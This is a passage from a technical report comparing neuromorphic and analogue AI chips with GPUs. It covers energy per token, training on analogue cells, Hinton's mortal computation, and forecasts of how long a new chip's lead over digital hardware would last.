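| Arithmetic, against a 32-bit network | 5.1 |
| Arithmetic, against a 3-bit network | About 3 |
| Arithmetic, against a 3-bit network that skips zeros | About 0.6 |
| Arithmetic, delivery and memory | 0.29 |

The last figure comes from Yan and colleagues' full model with 4-bit weights. It means neurons can fire in at most 5.7% of the time steps. Longer windows lower this limit. With 8-bit weights, it falls from about 30% for one time step to 8% for three.

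The model probably overestimates the energy needed to deliver spikes, because it counts a separate delivery for each neuron that receives one. On a real chip, one packet can serve many neurons in the same core. Lower delivery energy would help spiking networks more than their non-spiking twins. For a network with four steps and a 10% firing rate, spiking uses less energy only if a signal crosses fewer than 0.46 links between cores on average. Two published ways of placing networks on chips average 0.64 and 1.5 links. If 64 inputs share each reading of the weights, as in a large batch, the limit falls to about 0.05.

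### Spiking against compressed networks

Yan and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to sort small images into ten classes. They measured how often the neurons fired, then entered the results into their energy model.

| Time steps | Accuracy, spiking | Accuracy, ordinary | Share of steps with a spike | Energy, spiking relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
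| 5 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |

With three steps, the spiking network used about as much energy as its non-spiking counterpart, but both were inaccurate. Matching the accuracy of a good ordinary network required more steps and more than twice the energy.

Other studies reach similar conclusions. *STEP* (2025) presents a platform for testing spiking versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. It finds that spikes save a little energy on arithmetic, but that a spiking transformer uses more energy overall than a compressed ordinary one once memory access is counted. *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) objects that researchers often compare spiking networks with unoptimised ordinary ones. It instead compares a spiking network that runs for *T* time steps with an ordinary network that uses *T* bits. This standard is more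 generous to spiking than that of Yan and colleagues, who match five time steps with 3 bits.

All these estimates depend on assumptions about hardware. Their main weakness is that they mostly consider rate coding, which needs many spikes to express a precise number. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) instead represented numbers by the timing of a single spike, in language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. These models did about as well as ordinary ones on language understanding and commonsense reasoning, but clearly worse at predicting text. Their energy use was again estimated from spike counts, not measured on a chip.

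### SpiNNaker2, Loihi 2 and Hala Point

SpiNNaker2 can also run ordinary neural networks, because each core has a small circuit for multiplying matrices. Scholze and colleagues measured the energy used to run six network layers on SpiNNaker2, an NVIDIA A100, and a Jetson Orin Nano, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and other devices. All three used 8-bit numbers.

When a layer multiplied a vector by a matrix, as in single-user decode, SpiNNaker2 used 3.5 to 21 times less energy than the A100 and 2 to 16 times less than the Jetson. When it multiplied two matrices, as in prefill, SpiNNaker2 used 1.5 to 4 times more energy than the A100 and about twice as much as the Jetson. It also took 24.5 milliseconds for the largest layer, compared with 0.03 on the A100. The test favoured SpiNNaker2 because such small layers cannot fully use an A100, but SpiNNaker2's older 22 nm process put it at a disadvantage.

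SpiNNaker2 reached 2.77 TOPS/W at best with 8-bit numbers. This is less than half the 6.4 TOPS/W that Katti and colleagues list, and below the B200's peak of about 4.5. The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, has 35,000 chips in eight racks and roughly the peak speed of 35 B200s. The software for using the whole machine is still under development.

Energy figures for Intel's first Loihi help explain why these chips do better with one input at a time. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a figure of 23.6 picojoules for processing one spike at one synapse. A B200 GPU at its peak could do more than fifty 8-bit multiply-accumulates with that energy. But if it fetches an 8-bit weight from high-bandwidth memory and uses it only once, the fetch alone takes 24 to 96 picojoules. Loihi's local memory is therefore an advantage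 when serving a single user, but that advantage disappears when a GPU can use each weight many times.

Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can simulate a billion neurons with 128 billion synapses. Each chip has only about 31 megabytes of memory, which gives the whole system about 36 gigabytes. Llama 3 70B has fewer weights than Hala Point has synapses, but it would fill almost all of that memory even with 4-bit weights.

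### NorthPole

IBM's 2014 chip TrueNorth had a million spiking neurons and drew 65 milliwatts. IBM's later NorthPole chip does not use spikes. It multiplies 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers in 256 cores, which share 224 megabytes of on-chip memory and need no external memory for weights.

In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 8 billion weights on 84 NorthPole cards. The system served 28 users at once, produced a token for each of them every 2.8 milliseconds, and drew 10 kilowatts including its servers. That is about 10,300 tokens per second, at almost 1 joule per token. A model with 70 billion weights would need a full rack of 288 cards.

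DeBole and colleagues do not compare their system with a GPU, but memory bandwidth gives a rough comparison. The 84 chips hold 18.8 gigabytes. A B200 GPU could read that much in 2.4 milliseconds, so at its theoretical limit one B200 could match the speed of all 84 chips on this model.

NorthPole looks better on smaller models. Sixteen cards ran a model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens per second and 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token, not counting the server. By the same bandwidth calculation, a B200 would use at least 16 millijoules per token if it had to read everything in the 16 chips' memory at each step. Real GPUs use more than this minimum, so the two may be about equally efficient here, even though NorthPole uses a much older 12 nm process. This is good evidence for keeping memory close to the arithmetic, but not for using spikes.

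### Language models on neuromorphic hardware

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's chip and ran it on 24 of them. Most of the model's weights can take only three values (a positive number, its negative, or zero), so the chip can add or subtract inputs instead of multiplying them. The model also replaces attention with a fixed-size memory, so the energy per token does not grow with the length of the text.

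The table gives each system's lowest energy use across several text lengths, always with one user.

| Model and hardware | Decode (millijoules per token) | Prefill (millijoules per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 370 million weights, Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 |
| Same model, H100 | 9,800 | 0.9 |
| Llama-type model, 400 million weights, Jetson | 719 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, 500 million weights, Jetson | 785 | 4.4 |

Loihi 2 used a little over half as much energy as the Jetson in decode, and was almost three times as fast. But the Jetson models used 16-bit weights. Compressing them to 8 bits would halve the data the Jetson reads for each token, which could remove most of the difference. The Qwen model also scored higher on a set of language tests, averaging 51% compared with about 40% for the model on Loihi 2. The H100 did badly in decode because serving a single user leaves most of it idle, but it beat Loihi 2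 in prefill on long texts.

The Loihi 2 results leave out the first and last layers, which convert between words and numbers and would need about seven more chips. Abreu and colleagues had estimated from tests of one chip that decode would use only 59 millijoules per token, a seventh of what the full system used. They expect further work to close much of this gap. The model isn't a spiking network in the usual sense, because its units send each other 16-bit numbers.

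SpiNNaker2 has run a smaller language model whose units send a signal only when their value passes a threshold. Scholze and colleagues report that it used 65 millijoules per inference, one-eighteenth of the energy an A100 used, but took eight times as long. The comparison was again for one input at a time.

Most of the larger spiking language models have never run on a neuromorphic chip. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two models, with 7 and 76 billion weights, that Chinese researchers built on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller successor with 5 billion weights. They made it by converting Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and it kept more than 95% of that model's average score on general tests.

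SpikingBrain2.0 starts answering a 4-million-token prompt ten times as fast as the original model. The speedup comes from a more efficient form of attention that also works on GPUs, rather than from spikes. Pan and colleagues can also turn the numbers passed between the model's layers into sequences of spikes in which 64% of the slots are empty. In simulation, a circuit that skips the empty slots used 46 to 48% less power than an ordinary 8-bit circuit.

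Even if the circuit is just as fast, the saving for a whole computer depends on how much of its energy goes to arithmetic. By Amdahl's law, halving the energy of arithmetic would make prefill for Llama 3 70B about 1.8 times as efficient, but would make no noticeable difference to single-user decode.

On ordinary hardware, a spiking model can use more energy than a conventional one. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that a spiking model with 194 million weights used about three times as much energy per token as GPT-2, an older OpenAI model of similar size, on the same GPU. On a CPU, it used 22% more. Its successor, *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), runs on a reprogrammable chip that can skip weights for silent inputs. Skipping these weights and unused parts of the key-value cache cut decoding energy by 28% compared with running the same model without skipping.

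Larger models may also need more time steps. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that using spikes would cut the energy used by attention by 85% in the smallest version of GPT-2 but by only 65% in the largest, because the largest needs more time steps.

### Sensors and small devices

The best results for spiking chips come from devices that wait for something to happen. A microphone, radar or motion sensor may produce little new information for minutes, and a spiking chip can stay almost idle in the meantime. It also doesn't need to batch inputs to work efficiently.

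*EdgeSpike* (2026) compares spiking networks on Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 with an ordinary 8-bit network on a common microcontroller. Across several sensing tasks, the neuromorphic chips used 18 to 47 times less energy. The largest saving was in recognising human activity by radar, but running the spiking network on the microcontroller cut energy use 4.6-fold for that task, which leaves about a tenfold gain from the neuromorphic chip. A low-power digital chip with dedicated neural-network circuits would be a tougher comparison than a general-purpose microcontroller.

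TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* cites a study in which Loihi 2 combined data from different sensors using 30 times less energy than a GPU and 100 times less than a CPU. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026) describes a spiking design that classifies emotions from brain signals in 18 microseconds, using 97.5% less energy than standard neural networks. Katti and colleagues mention an insect-sized drone that Loihi steers using camera data.

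The energy used by the rest of the device can cancel such savings. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 was faster and used less energy than a CPU or GPU during the calculation, but loading the network and exchanging data with the chip took 10 to 100 times more energy than on the other systems. This overhead matters less for a sensor that loads its network once and runs it for months.

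### The argument over the field's future

In *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (*Nature*, 2025), Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that the field should now build systems large and fast enough for complex real-world tasks. They want researchers to develop algorithms, chips and software together, and to give many more people access to large machines. Scholze and colleagues add that AI models are themselves becoming more like neuromorphic ones. Some proposed mixture-of-experts designs have a million tiny experts and use only a few at a time. GPUs handle such irregular work poorly, while a chip with many independent cores can leave most of them idle.

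Bill Dally of NVIDIA is one of the best-known sceptics. He and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, urged caution in a debate reported in Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high performance computing*, while Kwabena Boahen and Ralph Etienne-Cummings argued in favour. According to TechTarget, Dally's main criticism is that spiking systems have not shown clear, repeatable gains on commercially important workloads. TechTarget also reports that critics say spikes represent numbers inefficiently in dense modern networks, and that analogue versions lose much of their advantage to conversion, storage and communication.

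An 8-bit number illustrates the objection about numbers. It can take 256 values, so a neuron that counts spikes would need 255 spikes to express the largest. Dally has an interest in defending GPUs, but calculations by Yan and colleagues independently support this point.

Designers of neuromorphic chips have partly solved this problem by letting each spike carry more data. Loihi 2 can attach a number of up to 32 bits to a spike, and SpiNNaker2 can attach up to 128 bits of data. One spike can then replace hundreds, although the receiving neuron generally has to multiply again. The neuromorphic approach still offers local memory and the ability to skip inputs that are zero, but digital accelerators already use both to some extent. Groq's chips keep their weights in local memory, and NVIDIA's GPUs can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern. Neuromorphic chips retain an advantage when the zeros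 appear unpredictably.

The objection to analogue circuits doesn't apply to Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2, which are digital. Mike Davies, who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, thinks spiking networks could greatly reduce power use and delays, but blames the slow progress partly on their need for dedicated hardware, better training methods and more mature software (Ward-Foxton, 2023, *What Is Holding Back Neuromorphic Computing?*). Those needs could explain why few companies use the chips, but the poor results against compressed networks come from the overhead of moving spikes and reading weights.

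On the evidence so far, Dally is right about data centres, where operators serve many users at once. The case for neuromorphic chips is much stronger in sensors and small robots, although many published comparisons are against weak rivals.

Peddie (2026), in *Intel’s Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a brain-inspired architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one. Such a chip would have to compete with the digital chips of the late 2030s.

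## Whether analogue and neuromorphic chips can train models

Most of the networks described so far were trained on GPUs, and the analogue or neuromorphic chip only ran the trained network. The largest network trained with all its weights on physical analogue hardware has about 205,000 weights, according to a survey in *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3 70B has about 340,000 times as many.

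### Why training is harder than running a model

Running a layer takes one matrix multiplication, and training it takes three calculations of that size. Consider again the layer with weights 2 and −1 for its first output and 1 and 3 for its second. With inputs of 3 and 2, the forward pass gives 4 and 9. Suppose the error signals for these outputs are 1 and 2. The other two calculations are:

- **The backward pass**, which uses the same weights to work out the error signals for the previous layer: 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and −1×1 + 3×2 = 5.
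- **The weight gradient**, which multiplies each error by each input: 1×3 = 3 and 1×2 = 2 for the first output's weights, and 2×3 = 6 and 2×2 = 4 for the second's.

Training then subtracts a small fraction of each gradient from the corresponding weight. If the fraction is 0.001, the first weight falls by 0.003, from 2 to 1.997.

An analogue array can do the backward pass with the same cells as the forward pass if the chip applies voltages to the columns and reads currents from the rows. This takes extra circuits, and the chip must store each layer's inputs until the backward pass reaches that layer. Calibration is also harder because the weights keep changing and each error in writing them affects all later steps.

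Gradients need more precision than the other numbers used in training. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model digitally and found that rounding its weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, while rounding its gradients to 8 bits ruined the training. A gradient adds up contributions from many examples, and these largely cancel. If one example contributes 10.0 and another −9.9, the total is 0.1, so a 1% error in either number is about as large as the total.

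### Updates too small to write

Suppose a cell covers weights from −3 to 3 in 1,000 equal increments, so the smallest change it can reliably make is 0.006. The example's first weight needs a change of 0.003, which the chip rounds down to zero. If the same change is needed at every training step, the weight never moves.

Most cells are much coarser. In *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that training usually needs at least 8 bits per cell to match digital accuracy, but resistive cells offer only about 4. Four bits give 16 steps, so the smallest change in the example would be 0.375, which is 125 times the required one.

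The chip can instead randomly choose whether to make each change, so that the average is correct. For an intended change of 0.003, it would make a change of 0.006 with a probability of one half. The coarser cell would change only about once in 125 updates, and each change would be about 125 times the intended size. Li and colleagues prove that the noise from these random changes leaves an error that further training does not remove.

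Writing is also uneven. In many cells, an upward pulse has less effect the closer the weight is to its maximum. Halfway between the middle and the top of the range, an upward pulse might raise the example weight by 0.003, while a downward pulse might lower it by 0.009. The two should cancel out, but together they lower the weight by 0.006.

Better memory cells would help with training. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes cells with 14-bit precision and even updates. A network of 640 weights, using noise levels measured from these cells, learned to recognise handwritten digits with 95.3% accuracy, compared with about 96.1% for a digital version. This result is encouraging for the cells, but the task is tiny.

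### How long the cells last

The largest training run that Wu and colleagues simulated made 5,028 updates of 491,520 tokens each. Llama 3 70B's training used about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a million updates at an illustrative 15 million tokens each. The table shows how much training different cells would survive if the chip rewrote every cell at every update.

| Cell | Rewrites it survives | Simulated run (5,028 updates) | Llama 3 70B (1 million updates) |
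|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 10,000 | About 2 runs | 1% of a run |
| Resistive | 1 million | About 200 runs | 1 run |
| Phase-change | 100 million | About 20,000 runs | 100 runs |

This result depends on batching. If a chip wrote to its cells after every token, even the phase-change cells would wear out in the first 0.001% of Llama's training.

Actual wear may be lower, because a small adjustment probably does less damage than a full rewrite. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), resistive cells survived 1.5 million weak pulses, with a full reset after every 5,000. Training a small network took about 1,000 pulses per cell, partly because the method skipped small updates. Wear therefore seems a smaller obstacle than precision for phase-change cells and good resistive ones.

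### Keeping the precise part digital

One remedy is to keep a precise digital record of the updates and write to a cell only when its updates add up to a full step. In the example, the record would hold 0.003 after the first update and 0.006 after the second. The chip would then send the cell one pulse and subtract 0.006 from the record. A 2020 version of this method trained a network of 199,000 weights on physical hardware to recognise handwritten digits.

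Wu and colleagues extended the method to a language model with 123.5 million weights, the largest in their survey, but only in simulation. As the models grew, their errors fell almost as fast as those of digitally trained models but remained higher at every size. For a model with 30 million weights, the loss (a measure of prediction error) was 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training. Based on the fitted trend, an analogue model would need about a third more weights and 80% more computation to match digital training.

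The possible energy savings are limited because the method calculates the weight gradients digitally. These calculations make up about a third of the arithmetic, so even if the analogue part used no energy, the overall arithmetic would become at most three times as efficient. The extra computation would reduce that to about 1.7 times. The simulation also used 16-bit input converters, which may use a lot of energy, but did not estimate how much.

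The results also depend on the type of cell. In a smaller test, digital training reached a loss of 1.84. Simulated lithium-based cells, the type used for the large model, reached 1.86, but phase-change cells did much worse, at 2.79. Li and colleagues note that electrochemical cells like the lithium-based ones are still hard to manufacture and combine with ordinary chips.

### Tiki-Taka

IBM's Tiki-Taka algorithms keep more of the work analogue. They collect gradients in a second array, where upward and downward pulses change each cell by different amounts. This imbalance pulls the cell back towards the point where the two effects are equal, which the algorithms treat as zero. Random pulses then largely cancel out, while a consistent gradient pushes the cell away from zero. At intervals, the chip reads the second array and adjusts the main weights accordingly. Later versions filter the readings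 digitally before adjusting the main weights.

The largest model in the survey to use this family of algorithms is an image-recognition network with 26.6 million weights, again in simulation. It had already been trained on other images using digital hardware, and the analogue training only adapted it to distinguish two or five new classes. The largest model trained from scratch had 4.3 million weights.

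Tiki-Taka also needs cells that can be adjusted in fairly fine steps. In simulations by Li and colleagues, it failed to train a small digit-recognition network when the cells had 20 or fewer steps. Their solution is to add more arrays, each storing a smaller correction to the ones before it. This worked in simulation, but the largest fully analogue network they trained had only about 80,000 weights.

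### Letting a physical system find the gradient

Equilibrium propagation trains a network without a separate backward pass. It uses a system that settles into a low-energy state, such as a network of resistors. The system settles once with only the input applied, then again while a weak signal nudges its output towards the right answer. The difference between the two states shows how to change each weight.

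For a resistor, the approximate gradient is

(*V*ₙ² − *V*₀²) / 2*β*,

where *V*₀ is the voltage across it in the first state, *V*ₙ the voltage in the second, and *β* the strength of the nudge. If *β* is 0.1 and the voltage rises from 0.50 to 0.52, the gradient is about 0.10, so training lowers the resistor's conductance. A weaker nudge makes the formula more accurate, but the voltage difference becomes harder to measure.

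Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer image-recognition network this way. Its top five guesses missed the right answer 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for ordinary training. But they did this on GPUs, and it is unclear whether a physical device could run their network efficiently. A related method has trained 8,200 weights on real hardware to recognise words in Braille.

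Renaudineau and colleagues avoided the backward pass in another way, by training each layer to respond differently to right and wrong labels. They trained up to 8,064 resistive cells to distinguish four species of bear with 89.5 to 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training on the same cells. A digitally trained network had already extracted the useful features from the images, and software did the multiplications using conductances measured from the chip.

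Physics-aware training can train almost any physical system that a computer can model. The real device processes the input, and a digital model of the device estimates how to change its settings. Because the errors are measured on the real device, the model need not be perfect. Rager and Webster describe experiments that trained crystals and microphones to perform simple audio and image classification. However, a digital computer still has to calculate the gradients, so the method is better suited to making efficient inference devices than to replacing the GPUs that train large models.

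### Training spiking networks

Digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 store weights exactly and don't wear out in this way, but their spiking neurons are hard to train. A neuron with a threshold of 10 sends nothing at 9 and a full spike at 10, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and gives no direction for training.

Surrogate gradients solve this by treating the jump as a smooth slope during the backward pass, while the forward pass still uses ordinary spikes. A neuron at 9 then gets a substantial gradient and one at 2 gets almost none. The backward pass has to go through every time step, so the computer must store or recalculate the neurons' earlier states. This suits GPUs with large memories better than the small cores of a neuromorphic chip.

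Researchers therefore usually train spiking networks, including large ones such as SpikingBrain, on GPUs. If they use a neuromorphic chip, they copy the weights to it afterwards. The only spiking network in the survey of analogue training has 314,000 weights, uses a learning rule based on the timing of spikes, and has only been simulated.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, describes a more basic disadvantage of learning on analogue hardware in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). He calls a computation "mortal" if it depends on the peculiarities of one particular device. A network could use very little power by learning to exploit its chip's imperfections, but its weights would not work properly on another chip. When the chip failed, what the network had learned would be lost.

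A new chip could learn to imitate the old one's answers, but Hinton considers this slow. Digital chips can run identical copies of a model on different data and average their weight changes, which is essential for training large models. Llama 3 70B would have taken almost 90 years to train on one B200, and mortal chips of the same speed could not share the work by exchanging weight changes. A company would also have to teach each chip separately before using it to serve customers.

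Analogue chips vary in how much their learned weights depend on the individual chip. Renaudineau and colleagues took the weights from one of their training runs, rounded them to six levels and wrote them into cells by a conventional method. Accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 90.1%. But software did the multiplications, so the network could not have learned to exploit imperfections in the rest of the circuit.

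Many chips with small errors could probably also train one model together by averaging their gradients. The shared weights would have to work on every chip, as in noise-aware training, so they could not be tailored to any one chip's peculiarities. Developers would lose some of the energy savings that make mortal computation attractive.

### Using inference chips in reinforcement learning

Chips that only run models could still contribute to training. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating answers took 49 to 58% of the time in its measurements. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of the computing resources when answers are up to 16,000 tokens long.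 If generation takes 70% of the time, a chip that generates answers ten times as fast would make the whole process 2.7 times as fast.

The chip would normally need new weights after every training step. *SortedRL* reports that generating one round of answers takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion weights. If generation takes up 70% of the step, the whole step takes about 25 minutes, or about 9 minutes with the faster chip. Rewritten about every 9 minutes, flash cells would last only about two months, but resistive cells would last almost 18 years.

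Reloading the model would take about 25 joules, much less than generating one long answer. This assumes two cells per weight and Renaudineau and colleagues' figure of 387 picojoules for a conventional write, including checks. Reloading quickly would be harder, since doing it in one minute means writing about a billion cells per second. Phase-change cells also drift fastest just after writing.

Developers can reduce the number of reloads. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that keep training on answers from earlier versions of the weights, although these answers become less useful as the model changes. Developers can also leave the main weights fixed and train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (2025) proposes storing an adapter in SRAM beside fixed resistive weights to correct errors in the analogue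 chip. The same arrangement could work for reinforcement learning if a small adapter can express what the model needs to learn.

Reloading therefore does not rule out the idea, but the gain may be small. Developers generate answers in large batches, and in the earlier estimates for 256 users, analogue chips were only 1.1 to 1.2 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. If generation uses 70% of the energy, the whole process would become 7 to 13% more efficient. The advantage could be larger near the end of each round, when only a few long answers are unfinished and the GPU's batch is small.

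Noise is also a problem, because training requires the probability that the model gave each token it chose. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even two digital programs with the same weights can produce different probabilities because they round differently, especially in mixture-of-experts models. Developers can correct for this by, for example, counting a token half as much if the generating chip gave it a probability of 0.2 and the training system gives it 0.1. Analogue noise would make such corrections larger and the training less reliable. A digital chip that keeps its weights in SRAM, like Groq's, could generate the tokens with much smaller errors, and its weights could be rewritten a practically unlimited number of times.

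## When AI hardware could follow its own performance curve

Long-range forecasts of AI computing power depend less on how good the first analogue or neuromorphic products are than on how quickly their successors improve. Even if a new kind of chip started far ahead of GPUs, it could lose its lead within a few years if GPUs improved faster. A chip that started behind could also overtake GPUs by improving faster than they do for long enough.

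### Weak and strong separate curves

AI hardware could have its own performance curve in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, digital AI chips improve faster than general-purpose processors made in the same factories. In the strong sense, a technology can improve without smaller digital transistors, for example by adding layers of memory or making cells that hold weights more precisely.

In the early 2000s, the graphics performance of GPUs grew faster than the performance of CPUs. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2005) reports growth of 1.7- to 2.3-fold a year for GPUs, against about 1.4-fold for CPUs. Even at 1.7-fold, the GPUs' advantage doubled about every three and a half years.

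CPUs and GPUs benefited from the same improvements in transistors but used them differently. As Owens and colleagues explain, CPUs devote many transistors to running one sequence of instructions faster, for example by guessing which instruction will come next, while GPUs devote more of theirs to arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, doubling the transistors in a CPU core makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, while doubling the number of arithmetic units can double the parallel work they do.

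The gap between GPUs and CPUs did not keep widening at that pace. A 2011 chart reproduced in *Sorting with GPUs* (2017) shows GPUs' 32-bit performance growing about 45% a year. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs. It found that GPUs were still faster, but CPUs were catching up because they had gained more cores and instructions that process several numbers at once. A type of chip that improves only slightly faster than others can therefore lose that advantage as they adopt the same ideas.

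It also depends on continued progress in transistors. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelled specialised chips over the next eight process nodes. If designers continue with current methods, matching past performance gains would take at least 78 times the chip area and 117 times the manufacturing cost by the last node. Cost would rise by a factor of about 1.8 per generation. Stacking chips would fit the extra area into the same footprint, but manufacturers would still have to make the extra silicon.

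Showing a weak separate curve would require comparing AI chips with general processors made on the same process nodes over several generations, with the number format fixed and profit margins excluded. NVIDIA's GPUs since 2017 do not clearly pass this test, because better manufacturing and larger chips explain most of the rise in their peak performance.

A strong separate curve would require several generations of the same technology, each better at complete tasks than the last, while the digital circuits around it stayed on one process node so that smaller transistors could not explain the gains. One large jump would not be enough. A tenfold gain spread over ten years averages 26% a year, but if it all comes with the first product, a forecaster has no reason to expect another 26% the following year.

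### The race against digital chips

Suppose a new chip reaches the market with *L* times the performance per dollar of digital chips. If digital chips improve at an annual rate *g* and the new chip at a slower rate *h*, the lead lasts

ln *L* / ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years.

The table assumes that digital chips continue to improve by 49% a year.

| Lead at launch | New chip stands still | New chip improves 20% a year | New chip improves 35% a year |
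|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.8 years | 5.1 years | 11 years |
| 10× | 5.8 years | 10.6 years | 23 years |
| 100× | 11.5 years | 21 years | 47 years |

If a chip launches with a 10-fold lead, improving it by 20% a year keeps it ahead for almost as much extra time as making it another 10 times better at launch would. Rivals that improve faster will still overtake it eventually.

The rate at which digital chips improve is uncertain. Epoch AI considers 36% to 66% a year plausible. If a rival chip had a 10-fold lead and did not improve, digital chips would catch up in 7.5 years at the lowest rate and 4.5 years at the highest. Most claims for analogue and neuromorphic chips also concern energy rather than price. The energy efficiency of leading digital chips has grown about 40% a year, and at that rate they would close a 10-fold lead in 6.8 years.

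A specialised chip's lead stops being useful before it disappears, because buyers will not switch for a tiny advantage. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, the chip had to be more than 1.5 times as fast as competing GPUs. If the specialised chip does not improve, a 10-fold lead falls to 1.5-fold after 4.8 years, and a 3-fold lead does so after 1.7 years.

Development takes up much of this time. Google needed 15 months for its first TPU, which used ordinary digital circuits. Jaihyuk Song, who headed Samsung's flash memory development, writes that the company's first memory with vertically stacked cells came after more than ten years of research. Hooker estimated 10 to 20 years for hardware made of new materials.

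The next table shows how far ahead of today's digital chips a laboratory design must be to match the digital chips available when it reaches the market, if nobody improves the design before then. The slower rate comes from the industry roadmap's values, which imply that digital arithmetic will become about 17% more energy-efficient each year until 2037.

| Time to market | Lead needed if digital chips improve 49% a year | Lead needed if they improve 17% a year |
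|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 5 years | 7.3× | 2.2× |
| 10 years | 54× | 4.9× |
| 20 years | 2,900× | 24× |

These figures are too strict because real developers would improve their design along the way. The 2,900-fold gain in the bottom row is also unlikely, since it exceeds the 50- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy efficiency that Ho and colleagues thought digital chips could still achieve.

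A technology that improves by 20% a year is falling behind if digital chips improve by 49% a year, but it would slowly extend its lead if they improved by 17%. A slowdown in digital chips would therefore help a new technology more than most improvements its developers could make.

### An independent way to improve

Flash memory is a good example of a chip technology that began to improve in a new way. Until 2013, manufacturers fitted more data on a chip by shrinking flat cells, reaching a feature size of about 15 nm. Manufacturers then began stacking cells vertically, as Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift*.

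The vertical cells were much larger than flat ones. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) notes that manufacturers went back to coarser processes of 30 to 50 nm, and the cells also needed extra space between them. In the industry's 2015 roadmap, which *Critical Need for a National Initiative in Low Temperature Plasma Research* (2020) reproduces, half the distance from one cell to the next is 15 nm in flat flash and 80 nm in vertical flash. A vertical cell therefore takes up about (80/15)², or 28, times the area. A stack of roughly 28 layers would fit as many cells into the same area as the best flat chip, and a taller stack would fit more.

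Samsung's first vertical product had 24 layers. Under the roadmap, the 80 nm spacing would stay unchanged until 2030 and nearly all further progress would come from more layers, with 128 to 192 in 2024 and 256 to 384 in 2028. Manufacturers added layers faster than that. SK Hynix, another Korean memory maker, planned to supply 321-layer chips from the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar, which works out to growth of about 24% a year since 2013. Manufacturers add layers mostly by depositing thin films and etching deep holes through many layers at once, which does not require ever finer features.

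Flash had other advantages. It already sold in huge quantities, the same companies could switch from flat to vertical chips, and computers could use the new chips without new software. Vertical chips continued an old trend rather than starting a faster one. Kim and colleagues estimate that bits per unit area have grown by about 30% a year on average since the 1980s.

Adding layers also has limits. One layer and its insulation are about 40 nm thick, so 321 layers are almost 13 micrometres high, and packaging restricts the total height. Manufacturers can make the layers thinner, but writing to a cell takes more than 20 volts, which can break through thin insulation. Kim and colleagues, some of whom work at Samsung, propose adding materials that need lower voltages and could allow more than 1,000 layers. *NAND Scaling Explained* (Lystrup, 2025) reports that adding layers is no longer the American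 manufacturer Sandisk's default way to cut costs. In June 2026, TechInsights' *2026 Storage NAND* still treated the 321-layer chip as a recent release.

Published results for analogue AI chips show no comparable trend. Of the five chips that Narayanan and colleagues compare, the newest has the least efficient arrays. The chips use different cells and were built for different purposes, so the comparison can't show whether any one type is improving. The number of weights per square millimetre rose about 12-fold from Mythic's 2022 flash chip to IBM and Micron's 3D NAND chip, but this was also a jump rather than a trend, because it came from switching to another kind of flash.

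The 3D NAND chip could, however, benefit from advances that the storage industry funds. If storage density grew 30% a year, such a chip could hold steadily larger models. But extra layers do not speed up its multiplications, so it would need another way to improve to compete with GPUs in prefill or large batches.

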